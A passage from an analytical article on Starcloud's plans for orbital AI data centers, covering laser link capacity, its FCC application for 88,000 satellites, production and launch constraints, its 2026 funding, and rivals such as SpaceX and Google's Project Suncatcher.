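Sending the raw data to the ground over a one-gigabit-per-second radio link would take 40 minutes. Each pass over a ground station lasts about ten minutes, so the transfer would take four passes, possibly spread over many hours. A list of a thousand ships and their positions might be 100 kilobytes, which the same link could send in under a millisecond.

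The table gives transfer times for other jobs at the full 25 gigabits per second. The model sizes assume two bytes for each parameter.

| Data | Size | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| A long question or answer in text | 10 kilobytes | 3 millionths of a second |
| Gemma 3, largest version (27 billion parameters) | 54 gigabytes | 17 seconds |
| One minute of radar data | 300 gigabytes | 1.6 minutes |
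| Llama 3.1, largest version (405 billion parameters) | 810 gigabytes | 4.3 minutes |
| A large collection of video | 1 petabyte | 3.7 days |

For a chatbot, the only long transfer is the model, which the operator uploads once. Radar analysis works too, although the radar produces data faster than the laser can carry it, so the radar satellite has to store some of it and send it later. Processing a petabyte of video that is already on the ground makes little sense. The laser link is unlikely to be the main limit on Starcloud-2, because the satellite has the same laser terminals as Starcloud-3 but a twenty-fifth of the power.

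A greater difficulty is that few other satellites can use the link yet. The manufacturer Muon Space plans to test the same terminals in early 2027 and deliver satellites with them in the following quarter, according to SpaceNews' *Starlink mini lasers to link Muon Space satellites for near real-time connectivity*. An imaging satellite without a compatible laser would have to send its raw data to the ground first, so sending it back up to Starcloud-2 would save no time. Hosted payloads avoid the problem because a camera on Starcloud-2 could pass its images to the GPUs by cable. That may be one reason hosted payloads make up so much of the early business.

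### What would count as success

The first test is whether the radiator unfolds and keeps several GPUs at a steady temperature while they run at full power for hours, then for months. Outsiders could judge the result only if Starcloud published the temperatures, the power going to the chips and how many hours they ran. It has published none of these for its first satellite.

Chip failures will be harder to interpret. At the 9 percent annual failure rate that Forethought assumes, five GPUs would have a 62 percent chance of getting through a year without losing one. A year without failures would therefore be only weak evidence that thousands of chips could last five or six years. Silent error rates would be more informative, because Google's tests suggest that these errors are common enough to measure on a few chips within months.

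Deutscher reports that the satellite will run training as well as inference, but Johnston said in the spring that Starcloud wouldn't be training models in space anytime soon. He probably meant large models, though. A few GPUs could fine-tune an existing one. A small training run would add little to what Starcloud-1 has already shown. It would be more useful to measure how quickly a wildfire alert reaches the ground, compared with an ordinary satellite that sends down raw images.

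The commercial test is whether customers renew. Early buyers may pay from research budgets or for the publicity of being first, and hosted-payload fees are mainly for carrying equipment rather than for computing. If a satellite operator or government agency used the GPUs for a year and then renewed at a similar price, that would be good evidence that selling computing to other satellites is a viable business.

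## Starcloud-3 and the plan for 88,000 satellites

Starcloud wants to fly tens of thousands of Starcloud-3 satellites, and it has to sell their computing to customers who won't pay the high premium that Starcloud-2's customers will. In December 2025, Johnston described the satellite to GeekWire as weighing about 2 tons and supplying 100 kilowatts. By the following spring, the figures were 3 tons and 200 kilowatts. That cuts the mass per kilowatt from 20 kg to 15 kg, so the same amount of power would cost a quarter less to launch. Starcloud doesn't appear to have explained how it achieved the reduction.

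### A satellite shaped for Starship

Johnston said Starcloud-3 would fit the "Pez Dispenser" that SpaceX developed to launch its own Starlink satellites from Starship. The rocket holds a stack of flat satellites and pushes them out one at a time through a slot in its side. A customer whose satellite fits the slot doesn't need a Starship with a large cargo door, but does need SpaceX's permission to use the dispenser. The whole satellite, including its solar arrays and radiators, also has to fold flat.

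Johnston expects 50 satellites to fit on one Starship. Together they would weigh 150 tons and supply 10 megawatts. If the rocket could lift only 100 tons, it would carry 33 satellites, which would supply 6.6 megawatts. Fifty satellites of the December version would have weighed 100 tons but supplied only 5 megawatts.

Starcloud hasn't published the satellite's dimensions, but the *Orbital Debris Assessment Report* in its license application gives a good idea of them. The report puts the satellite's average cross-section, as seen from different directions, at 0.221 square meters per kilogram, or 663 square meters for a 3-ton satellite. A thin, flat object has almost no area when seen edge-on, so by the report's formula its full face is about twice the average, or 1,326 square meters, the size of five tennis courts. This is about what a 200-kilowatt satellite should need for its solar arrays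 and radiators together, which supports Johnston's description.

Like Starcloud-2, each satellite would carry two laser terminals. It would send its traffic through Starlink and similar networks instead of through the "train" of Starcloud's own satellites that Johnston had planned in December.

A single 25-gigabit terminal has more than enough capacity for text. At the 70 megabytes per kilowatt-hour implied by Gaalema and colleagues' estimate, a 200-kilowatt satellite would produce 14 gigabytes of text an hour. Sending it would take 31 megabits per second, about 1/800 of the terminal's capacity. The terminal could handle the traffic even if customers sent 100 times as much text as they received. Johnston told SpaceNews that the satellites would handle inference that can wait at least 50 milliseconds for a reply, such as writing code, back-office work and customer service.

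### When it could fly

In May 2026 Johnston told SpaceNews that Starship might carry customers' satellites by mid- to late 2028. In a SpaceNews interview published the same week, he said "probably 2029 or 2030". He based the later dates on Starship launching SpaceX's first V3 Starlink satellites in late 2026 or early 2027, and customers waiting another 18 to 24 months. Those assumptions give a range of mid-2028 to early 2029, so he may have been allowing for delays or thinking of when Starcloud could launch in large numbers.

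| Event | Date the company has given | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's space module flies | Late 2028 | Nvidia and Starcloud finishing the design |
| First Starcloud-3 launch | Mid-2028 to 2030 | Starship carrying customers' satellites |
| 10 gigawatts for Crusoe | From 2032 | About 50,000 satellites in orbit |
| All 88,000 satellites | None | FCC approval, cheap and frequent Starship launches, and a very large factory |

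Starcloud told the FCC that orbital data centers would be the most cost-effective way to deliver computing "this decade". By Johnston's timeline, the first Starcloud-3 would reach orbit with at most two and a half years left in the decade.

### What Starcloud asked the FCC for

Starcloud filed its application on 4 February (Starcloud, 2026), and the FCC accepted it for review on 13 March. The main document is only five pages long and describes the satellites in general terms.

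| Subject | What Starcloud told the FCC | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Up to 88,000, alike in size and mass | The size, mass and power |
| Orbits | Dawn-dusk, 600 to 850 km up, in shells up to 50 km thick | Which altitudes, and how many satellites in each shell |
| Communications | Lasers to other companies' networks, with radio as a backup | Whether networks other than Starlink will agree |
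| Lifetime | Five years | When Starcloud would launch and replace them |
| Brightness | "Established brightness mitigation measures" | Which measures, and how bright the satellites would be |

Starcloud says it will focus on "lightly used" altitudes. The term has no accepted definition, according to *SWF Filing* (2026), a comment to the FCC from the Secure World Foundation, which works on space sustainability. Low Earth orbit had about 15,000 active satellites at the time, so Starcloud's constellation would bring the total to almost seven times that number.

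The FCC's technical form asks for the details of every orbit. On its form, *Satellite Space Station Authorizations*, Starcloud described only two satellites, one at 600 km and one at 850 km, saying that listing every combination of orbit and antenna would produce too much data. Two examples are enough to check the backup radio signals, but they don't show how crowded each orbital shell would be.

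Starcloud also asked permission to train AI models, but its application rules out the docked structure that Johnston says large-scale training would need. The application's debris report states that the satellites won't operate close to one another and that any future system that did would need separate approval. Starcloud-4, which matches the white paper's 5-gigawatt design, would also need that approval. Starcloud was still showing a video of Starcloud-4 on its website in March, according to isstracker.pl's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation*.

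In its *Waiver Requests*, Starcloud asked the FCC to excuse it from several rules. One requires an operator to launch half its satellites within six years and all of them within nine. Another requires a bond of up to $5 million, which the operator can lose if it misses those deadlines. Starcloud argued that the rules exist to stop companies from hoarding radio frequencies, and that it needs very little spectrum and claims no priority over other users.

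That is a reasonable argument about spectrum, but Starcloud would also have trouble meeting the deadlines. Its production goal is 100 satellites a week. If it reached that rate on the day it received its license, it would have built 31,200 satellites after six years, when the rule requires 44,000 in orbit. After nine years it would have built 46,800, just over half of the planned 88,000.

To show that the plan wasn't speculative, Starcloud cited $13.1 billion in "letters of interest from hyperscale cloud operators", the same value as the 10-gigawatt Crusoe deal that Johnston called a contract. If the letters cover that deal, Crusoe has probably not committed to buying anything, because a letter of interest normally isn't binding.

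### Batteries, coolant and dead satellites

The debris report gives more detail about the design than the rest of the application. Each satellite has two unfolding solar arrays, thrusters that use a water-based propellant, and pumps that circulate liquid at less than twice atmospheric pressure. Its small batteries run only essential systems during what Starcloud calls "rare eclipses" and never power the computers.

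This helps explain the satellite's low weight. Batteries that could run the computers through the longest eclipses at 600 km would add roughly 600 to 1,000 kg to a 3-ton satellite. Without them, the computers have to shut down each time the satellite enters the Earth's shadow. At the worst point in the year, it would lose about 21 minutes of computing in every 97-minute orbit. An operator could move chatbot requests to satellites still in sunlight, but a customer running a long job on one satellite would have to save its progress and restart it about 15 times a day.

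On the FCC's form, Starcloud stated that its satellites contain a liquid that would form lasting droplets if it leaked. It did not name the liquid or say how long the droplets would stay in orbit. The liquid is probably the coolant, since the propellant is water-based, unless Starcloud left the word "not" out of its answer. Small debris could puncture a radiator of several hundred square meters, and the leaked droplets could endanger other satellites.

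Starcloud gives two accounts of how its satellites would come down. In the main document it promises "controlled" re-entry, in which an operator steers a satellite toward empty ocean. In the debris report it says it will attempt this but plans on uncontrolled re-entry, in which nobody chooses where the satellite falls. The company says the whole satellite will burn up either way. It says in one place that analysis with NASA's software has already confirmed that the risk to people is within the limit, and in another that the company has not yet done the full assessment.

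The limit for each satellite is a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone on re-entry. If the satellites last five years, 17,600 would re-enter each year, as the American Astronomical Society (2026) calculated in its comments to the FCC. If each just met the limit, they would be expected to injure or kill almost two people a year. The risk would be far lower if the satellites burn up as completely as Starcloud says they will.

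Starcloud calculates that a satellite that died at 850 km before it could be brought down would stay in orbit for 16.2 years, compared with the five that the FCC normally allows after a mission ends. The company says it will successfully dispose of at least 99 percent of its satellites and is aiming for 99.9 percent. At 99 percent, 176 disposals a year would fail. If all of those satellites were at 850 km, about 2,900 dead satellites would eventually be in orbit at once, each with solar arrays and radiators the size of several tennis courts and no way to avoid a collision. At 99.9 percent there would be about 290, and at lower altitudes they would fall sooner.

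### How many satellites could work at once

At 200 kilowatts each, 88,000 satellites would supply 17.6 gigawatts, 12 percent less than the 20 gigawatts Starcloud advertises. Each would have to produce 227 kilowatts to reach 20 gigawatts. But Johnston said "about 20", and losses on board could matter much more than this shortfall. If the 200 kilowatts is the output of new solar panels, Turyshev's assumptions leave 118 to 139 kilowatts for the computers, depending on the age of the panels. The constellation would then have about 11 gigawatts for computing.

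The 88,000 satellites would together weigh 264,000 tons. Launching them would take 2,640 Starship flights at 100 tons each, or 1,760 at 150 tons. Under the current limit of 145 Starship launches a year, that would take 12 to 18 years even if SpaceX gave every flight to Starcloud. At Johnston's $500 per kilogram, the launches would cost $132 billion. His cost target implies roughly $1 million per satellite, so building them would add $88 billion, excluding chips.

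Building them at 100 a week would take 17 years. With a five-year life, the first satellites would wear out long before the last ones left the factory, so the constellation would never reach 88,000. The number working at once is:

Satellites built per year × years each one lasts = 5,200 × 5 = 26,000

The table applies the same formula to the other limits and targets, assuming that no satellite fails early.

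| Case | Satellites a year | Working at once | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 Starships a year, 33 satellites on each | 4,785 | About 24,000 | 4.8 GW |
| Factory goal of 100 a week | 5,200 | 26,000 | 5.2 GW |
| 145 Starships a year, 50 satellites on each | 7,250 | About 36,000 | 7.3 GW |
| Enough for Crusoe's 10 gigawatts | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10 GW |
| Enough for the full constellation | 17,600 | 88,000 | 17.6 GW |

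The factory goal matches the number of launches now allowed well, but it falls far short of Starcloud's two big promises. Production at that rate would never supply more than about half of what Crusoe is supposed to get. If Starcloud began building 100 satellites a week at the start of 2029 and launched every one, it would have 15,600 satellites, or 3.1 gigawatts, when the Crusoe deal is due to begin in 2032.

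If each satellite lasted ten years, building 100 a week would sustain a fleet of 52,000, though their chips would be very old by the end. Just to sustain 88,000 satellites that last five years each, Starcloud would have to build 338 a week and launch about one Starship a day with a full 150-ton payload.

The 88,000 figure is probably the most satellites Starcloud might ever want to fly, since the company applied for "up to" that number without committing to a schedule. A constellation of 26,000 would still be more than twice the size of Starlink, which had about 10,000 satellites in orbit in March 2026.

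### The Woodinville factory

By August, Starcloud was moving into 100,000 square feet (about 9,300 square meters) in Woodinville, according to The Next Web. That is about three times the size reported in March. The company had 25 employees by August. On LinkedIn, Johnston set a goal of 100 satellites a week but gave no date.

That rate means finishing a satellite every 100 minutes, day and night. Each would generate more power than the International Space Station. SpaceX began launching Starlink satellites in 2019 and had 10,000 in orbit by March, an average of fewer than 30 a week, not counting those that had already burned up.

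Floor space could also be a problem. If each satellite spent a week in the building for assembly and testing, 100 would be there at once, and each would have 93 square meters, including aisles and storage. One Starcloud-3 with its arrays and radiators fully open would cover about a seventh of the floor. The company will probably have to unfold only a few satellites for testing, or do much of the work elsewhere.

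It would also need about a gigawatt of solar arrays a year, plus radiators to match. Johnston told SpaceNews that supplies were not yet an issue because Starcloud was still small, but would be "something to think about" toward the end of the decade.

### Nvidia's module for space

Starcloud is helping Nvidia develop the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, an orbital version of the chips that follow Blackwell. Johnston described it to SpaceNews as "optimized for mass, thermal and radiation", which does not indicate its speed. Nvidia's ground version was in full production by July 2026, but the space version did not yet exist in August. Starcloud hopes to fly it in late 2028.

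Johnston told TechCrunch that his engineers were working on three questions, according to The Next Web.

The first is how hot the chip should run. If the radiator weighs 5 kg per square meter, as Turyshev assumes, running it at 60 °C instead of 20 °C would save 950 kg, almost a third of the satellite's weight. But the heat would also make an ordinary Rubin GPU slower and less efficient, so a chip designed to stay fast and efficient when hot would be very valuable to Starcloud.

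The engineers also have to decide where to put the radiation shielding. Aluminum plates 10 mm thick on both sides of 100 modules, each 10 cm square, would weigh 54 kg, a fifth of the weight of shielding that enclosed all the servers. Particles could still enter at the edges, but a purpose-built module could place its most sensitive parts, such as the memory, where the shielding is thickest.

Finally, the hardware has to survive launch, and one of the five GPUs on Starcloud-1 did not. Nvidia can stiffen the module and attach its parts more firmly from the start, whereas Starcloud had to adapt boards made for ordinary servers.

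Starcloud's satellites could fly ordinary GPUs with heavier protection if the module is late, although The Next Web describes it as the chip that Starcloud's plan depends on. The module would help, but Starcloud told the FCC that its satellites could carry "a range of different computing hardware", and it wants customers to choose and pay for their own chips. The age of the module's design may be a bigger drawback than a delay. By late 2028 the Vera Rubin design will have been in full production for more than two years, and a satellite launched then would still be using it in 2033.

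### A payload for the Moon

On 30 September 2026 Firefly Aerospace, a US maker of rockets and lunar landers, announced that it would carry a Starcloud computer to lunar orbit. The payload, called SC-1L (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Starcloud отправит ИИ-модуль на лунную орбиту на борту космического аппарата Firefly Aerospace*), will demonstrate data processing there (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*).

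The computer will travel on Elytra Dark, a spacecraft that will also carry Firefly's Blue Ghost lander to the Moon. Firefly Aerospace's *Blue Ghost Mission 3* gives a launch date of no earlier than 2028. After releasing the lander, Elytra will stay in orbit to relay the lander's signals. It will also photograph the Moon for more than five years, according to Firefly Aerospace's *New Ocula imaging service offers high-resolution ultraviolet and visible spectrum imaging*. Processing those images would be an obvious job for SC-1L, because sending raw data to Earth is much harder from the Moon than from low orbit.

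Johnston told GeekWire in December 2025 that the company was considering lunar orbits, partly because they have less radiation than low Earth orbit. This may be true of the average dose, since a spacecraft near the Moon is far from the protons trapped in Earth's magnetic field. But that field also deflects many cosmic rays and particles from solar eruptions, so a chip near the Moon is much less protected from them. SC-1L could measure how often these particles cause errors.

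The mission does little to advance the 88,000-satellite plan. It won't test a large radiator or Starship, and Starcloud is paying Firefly for the flight and will earn revenue only if someone else pays to use the computer.

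## August 2026: a further $250 million and the shortage of rockets

Starcloud was raising money again about a month after it announced the March round. It told investors it was in talks to raise at least $200 million at a valuation of about $2.2 billion, according to a person involved in the deal who spoke to The Information. On 21 August 2026 it announced a $250 million raise at a $2.3 billion valuation, which brought its total funding to $450 million.

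Starcloud called the deal an extension of its Series A, although the valuation had doubled. Manhattan West, an investment firm that had joined the March round, led the deal. Benchmark, EQT, Soma, NFX and 776 invested again. The new investors included Nvidia, Cisco Investments, Cedar Capital, Goanna Capital and Standard Capital. If everyone paid the same price, the investors got 10.9 percent of the company for their $250 million. Lauren Selig of Manhattan West became a board observer, a role that normally allows attending meetings but not voting.

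Starcloud (2026) said in its press release that it would spend the money on expanding the factory, engineering work with Nvidia on its chip module for space, and "procurement of future launch allocation".

One unnamed person told TechCrunch that Nvidia invested $25 million. The Next Web notes that neither company has confirmed the figure. If the figure is right, Nvidia supplied a tenth of the money and owns about 1 percent of Starcloud. Nvidia could earn far more by selling chips, since the chips on one full Starship would cost about $250 million.

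Johnston said Nvidia invested because of the data from Starcloud-1, and that Nvidia did more technical checking than any venture investor. Nvidia is better placed than most to judge that data, so its investment is some evidence that the H100 performed well. It is weaker evidence that $2.3 billion was a fair valuation, because Nvidia can profit from selling chips even if it overpays for its shares in Starcloud.

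### Why the price doubled

Raising $200 million at $2.2 billion would have valued Starcloud at $2 billion before the new money, close to the $2.05 billion in the final deal. If the figures from the talks are accurate, investors were discussing nearly the final price within about a month of the March announcement, so later events probably explain little of the increase.

| 2026 | At Starcloud | Around it |
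|---|---|---|
| Late March | Announces its Series A and its work on Nvidia's module | SpaceX is preparing to sell shares to the public |
| About a month later | In talks at $2.2 billion | Musk is promoting orbital data centers to SpaceX's future shareholders |
| May | Orders laser terminals; plans to launch Starcloud-2 in January 2027 instead of October 2026 | SpaceX publishes its prospectus; Blue Origin's New Glenn explodes |
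| June and July | No major announcement | SpaceX joins the stock market and stops taking rideshare bookings beyond late 2028 |
| August | Has 25 employees, a larger factory and two places on 2027 rideshares; closes the round | Musk says SpaceX will retire Falcon 9 |

Starcloud doesn't appear to have reported any technical result or large sale in the month between the March announcement and the talks. SpaceX's stock market listing is the more likely cause. BNN Bloomberg's *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at US$2.3 billion in latest funding* (2026) credits the listing with reviving investors' interest in space companies, including those planning orbital data centers.

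The March price may also have been low. Johnston said at the time that he could have raised three times as much on the same terms, which suggests some investors who missed out would have paid more.

Between the talks and the closing, Starcloud's launch prospects got worse while its valuation hardly changed. Investors may have thought Nvidia's support made up for this, or cared more about getting a stake in the field. A valuation that depends on enthusiasm for SpaceX could also fall if that enthusiasm fades. Since June, investors who want to bet on orbital data centers have been able to buy SpaceX shares instead.

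### Falcon 9 closes to customers

Johnston told TechCrunch that securing launches had become one of Starcloud's biggest costs. The immediate reason is that SpaceX is replacing Falcon 9, the rocket that carried Starcloud-1, with Starship.

By early August at least seven spacecraft companies had learned that Falcon 9 was full for every type of mission until 2028 or 2029, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's satellite ambitions squeeze out rivals reliant on its rockets* (2026). SpaceX had also stopped taking rideshare bookings beyond late 2028 or early 2029. *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9* (Foust, 2026) reported that executives at a conference in Paris in September said privately that it was "effectively impossible" to buy a Falcon 9 for any commercial mission.

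Johnston describes Falcon 9 as "scheduled to end in 2028", but SpaceX had not formally announced a date by late September. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it would keep the rocket for specialized missions, such as carrying NASA crews and national security payloads. Musk wrote on 22 August that Falcon 9 would retire once Starship was flying "reliably several times per week", according to Basenor's *SpaceX Winds Down Falcon 9 as Starship Takes Over Starlink Duty*. The current limit of 145 Starship launches a year allows just under three a week. Falcon 9 may therefore keep flying well after 2028, but mostly for SpaceX and the US government.

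SpaceX has a strong reason to keep its rockets for itself. Starlink's share of Falcon 9 missions rose from 54 percent in 2020 to about 79 percent in the first seven months of 2026, by Reuters' count. Analysts told Reuters that a Starship carrying Starlink satellites could bring SpaceX tens of millions of dollars more than one carrying a customer's payload.

Starcloud already has launch slots for its two 2027 satellites. SpaceX advertises rideshares to near-polar orbits at $350,000 for the first 50 kg and $7,000 for each additional kilogram, according to *I booked the first used Falcon 9 booster* (Halliwell, 2026). At those rates, launching a 450 kg Starcloud-2 would cost $3.15 million.

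A customer that misses its flight can move its payment to another flight for a fee of 5 to 10 percent, but it may have trouble finding a place. In May, every rideshare flight listed on SpaceX's website through the end of 2027 was full, according to ISS Tracker's *Exolaunch and SEOPS purchase Falcon 9 launches for dedicated rideshare missions*. If either satellite is late, it might have to wait until 2028.

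More seriously, Starcloud is losing its fallback. In March, Johnston said that if Starship was late, the company would keep launching smaller satellites on Falcon 9. That plan now works only until about the end of 2028, and only if Starcloud can find places on Falcon 9 flights. After that, it will need Starship or another company's rocket.

### Starship reaches orbit

Starship reached orbit for the first time in late September, on its 14th flight, and released its first payloads there. SpaceX launched it again on 13 November and planned to catch both stages with the mechanical arms of its launch towers.

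SpaceX caught only the upper stage. The booster's engines shut down too early during descent, and the booster destroyed itself over the Gulf of Mexico after its guidance system detected that it was out of position. The upper stage released 26 Starlink satellites, circled the Earth 14 times and returned to Texas after 22 hours, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026). *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (Boyle, 2026) reported that three of the satellites carried cameras to inspect the upper stage's heat shield.

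The catch matters to Starcloud because low launch prices depend on reusing the upper stage. By Forethought's figures, reusing it as well as the booster would cut SpaceX's cost per kilogram by more than half. SpaceX had caught three boosters on earlier flights and reused at least one, but it doesn't appear to have flown any upper stage twice by early December. In August, Musk expected to try that at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

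The autumn flights fit the early end of Johnston's timetable. SpaceX planned to carry its first new-generation Starlink satellites on the September flight. If customers then waited the 18 to 24 months Johnston expected, their wait would end between spring and autumn 2028.

Starcloud-3's flat shape is also an advantage, because the slot in the side of the first operational Starships won't suit the bulky satellites that many other companies build. Foust reports that SpaceX has offered a version with a larger door, but that nobody knows how available it will be.

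But a working Starship might not have room for Starcloud. SpaceX needs it for Starlink, for its own orbital data centers and for NASA's Moon landings, which require dozens of refueling flights and tests. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that it "may prioritize our own launch payloads" over those of other customers. It has booked some commercial customers on Starship, but Starcloud has not announced a booking.

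### The other rockets

None of the alternatives is ready to replace Falcon 9.

Blue Origin's New Glenn, a large rocket with a reusable booster, is the closest in purpose. One exploded on its launch pad in late May, wrecking the equipment that raises the rocket and damaging the tower, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn flights by year’s end* (2026). In late October Blue Origin was still aiming to fly in November. A week later it postponed the flight to 2027 because repairs were slow, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027*. The company wants a larger version to fly more than 100 times a year but hasn't said when. It also plans its own orbital data centers, so Starcloud would again be buying launches from a competitor.

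United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, had not flown its Vulcan rocket since a booster problem in February. The return flight on 15 November failed, losing 40 satellites for Amazon's internet network, according to SatNews' *ULA Vulcan Centaur Suffers Anomaly During Return to Flight* (2026). Three days later, ULA said too little fuel had reached the first-stage engines, but it was still looking for the root cause, according to Wall's *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'* (2026). Even when Vulcan returns, Amazon will need many of its flights.

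Rocket Lab's Neutron had not reached the launch pad by August. Halliwell, a former chief technology officer of the satellite operator SES, thinks Neutron and Relativity Space's Terran R may not fly regularly until 2033 or 2034. Those dates are one investor's judgment, but new rockets often take years to go from a first flight to regular service.

Starcloud could also try to get a whole Falcon 9. A few companies bought them before sales largely stopped. Portal Space Systems bought one for a 2028 mission and is selling the spare room, and the launch brokers Exolaunch and SEOPS bought others to run their own rideshares. A SEOPS executive told Payload that the company expects its rideshares to cost more than SpaceX's did.

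A whole Falcon 9 has a list price of $74 million and can lift up to 22 tons. By weight, it could carry 48 Starcloud-2 satellites for about $1.5 million each. That is half the rideshare price and might suit the business of computing for other satellites, but Falcon 9 would be far too expensive for Starcloud-3. Seven Starcloud-3 satellites would weigh 21 tons and supply 1.4 megawatts, so launching them would cost about $53,000 per kilowatt, compared with $7,500 on Starship at Johnston's $500 per kilogram. In practice, a Falcon 9 would carry fewer of either satellite, because it can lift less to near-polar orbits and its nose cone might fill up before it reached its weight limit.

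### Cowboy Space builds its own

Cowboy Space, another company planning orbital data centers, decided to develop its own rocket, according to Payload's *Starcloud Announces $250M Series A Extension*. The Next Web reports that a rival concluded there were not enough rockets and raised $275 million to build one; this rival is probably Cowboy Space.

If the rocket works, Cowboy Space won't have to wait for SpaceX or pay its profit margin. But $275 million is not much for such a project. SpaceX spent about $300 million developing the first version of Falcon 9 more than 15 years ago, and that version was not reusable. A new rocket would also have to become very cheap to fly before it could compete with Starship to launch data centers that serve customers on Earth. If Halliwell is right about how long Neutron and Terran R will take, a company that started in 2026 is unlikely to be launching regularly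 by 2029.

Starcloud's choice is less risky, since a rocket program could easily use up Starcloud's $450 million and still fail. But at the reported $90 million for a Starship flight, the whole August round would buy only two flights, enough for 100 satellites. Starcloud may instead use the money for deposits on several flights and pay the rest later.

### If there are no Starship slots in 2029

Johnston told TechCrunch that failing to book any SpaceX launches in 2029 would be "challenging for us". It would probably not put Starcloud out of business, as long as the company had kept its spending under control.

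Starcloud could best prepare by launching more Starcloud-2 satellites in 2027 and 2028 on the brokers' Falcon 9 flights. Johnston says computing for other satellites makes financial sense at Falcon 9 prices. Satellites launched in 2028 could bring in revenue until 2033 if they lasted five years.

Starcloud could also put its computers on other companies' spacecraft, as it plans to do with Firefly in lunar orbit. Military work might be another way to reach orbit, because SpaceX intends to keep Falcon 9 available for national security payloads, but Starcloud would need a government customer willing to buy the launch.

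Adapting Starcloud-3 to New Glenn or another rocket would be harder. Starcloud would have to change how the satellite folds and is released, and it would probably pay much more per kilogram than it hopes to pay for Starship. Starting that work would make sense only if one of those rockets were flying regularly.

Starcloud could afford to wait for launches if it held back production at its factory. Fifty employees might cost $15 million a year, a small part of what it has raised. But at Johnston's target of about $1 million per satellite, building 100 a week would cost $100 million a week, and the August round would cover only two and a half weeks. Starcloud can't sensibly approach that rate until it has enough launches to carry the satellites.

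At the factory's target rate, each year of delay would also mean about 5,200 fewer satellites, or one gigawatt less capacity. If launches began in 2030 instead of 2029, Starcloud would have at most 2.1 gigawatts in orbit when its 10-gigawatt plan with Crusoe is due to start in 2032. SpaceX could be well ahead by then. According to Deutscher, it plans to begin mass-producing its own AI satellite, with about the same computing capacity as Starcloud-3, as early as the end of 2027.

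## SpaceX, Google and the regulators in 2026

SpaceX launched Starcloud's only satellite and is selling the company the laser terminals for its next ones. Starcloud-3 also depends on SpaceX's Starship. But SpaceX plans to run its own data centers in orbit, and on 25 November 2026 it became the first company to get FCC approval for a large constellation of them.

Elon Musk says SpaceX doesn't hold competitors back. On the company's first earnings call, in August, he said SpaceX launches rival constellations at the same price other customers pay, according to *SpaceX首次财报电话会议万字实录* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), a Chinese transcript of the call. Rivals could still wait longer for a launch, because SpaceX may put its own payloads first.

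### Starmind

The satellites in SpaceX's Starmind constellation would be 70 to 75 meters across and orbit 500 to 1,002 km up, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Like Starcloud's satellites, they would send their traffic by laser through Starlink.

If each satellite supplied about 200 kilowatts, as Starcloud-3 is meant to, a million of them would supply 200 gigawatts. That is more than four times the power that all the world's data centers used on average in 2024. At SpaceX's target of 7 to 10 kg per kilowatt, each satellite would weigh 1.4 to 2 tons, and all of them together up to 2 million tons. Musk said in August that Falcon rockets carry about 2,500 tons to orbit a year and that he wants Starship to carry more than a million.

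In March, SpaceX described one possible arrangement in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). Half the satellites would fly in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator, and the other half in 44 sun-synchronous rings of more than 11,000 satellites each. Neighbors in a ring would be about 4 km apart, a distance they cover in roughly half a second.

### What SpaceX has told investors

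At the World Economic Forum in January, Musk said that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years, according to The Next Web. He also predicted that orbit would have more AI capacity than Earth within five years.

SpaceX was much more cautious in the filing for its stock market listing, where it wrote that its orbital computing plans involved unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). US law requires companies to list their risks, and a broad warning also protects them from lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence that SpaceX privately doubts the plan. But it does show that the company was not prepared to promise investors Musk's timetable.

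SpaceX's data centers on the ground already bring in a lot of money. The AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use them, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. By August, SpaceX had signed another $6.7 billion of cloud contracts, lasting about six months.

SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of June and planned to have more than 2 by the end of the year. Musk has since said it could add about 10 gigawatts on the ground in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). Starcloud's factory would take almost ten years to build that much capacity, even at its target of 100 satellites a week. SpaceX can wait for orbital computing to become profitable because it is selling the same service from the ground.

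### Why choose Starcloud?

Johnston has acknowledged that Starcloud will have higher costs than SpaceX, so it needs something other than price to attract customers. Its main difference from SpaceX is that it wants to host customers' own chips. A cloud company could offer computing in orbit under its own name without renting GPUs from SpaceX, which develops the Grok AI models and competes with many potential customers.

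This is a sensible position, but Anthropic's lease suggests it may not be worth much. Anthropic competes directly with Grok but still rents from SpaceX, presumably because SpaceX had capacity available. A customer that chose Starcloud to avoid SpaceX would still depend on SpaceX's rockets and, at first, its laser network.

Starcloud's independence may matter more to government agencies and satellite operators, which often want a second supplier.

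### Google buys a rocket from Blue Origin

Google's Project Suncatcher has a different design, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe in their paper as a cluster of 81 satellites flying within 1 km of its center, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. At that distance, lasers can carry far more data than Starcloud's terminals can, so the cluster could work as one large computer. Keeping the satellites in formation without collisions is harder than flying them separately.

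In November Google ordered a launch for Suncatcher satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket, according to *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 2026). New Glenn can lift about 45 tons, so Google may be planning to launch much more than the two prototypes due in early 2027, although it could share the rocket with other customers.

The order shows that an orbital data center company can buy a large launch from someone other than SpaceX. But New Glenn won't fly again before 2027, and a delay would do much more harm to Starcloud than to Google. Starcloud also now has another competitor for New Glenn's flights.

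### Kyber Galaxy

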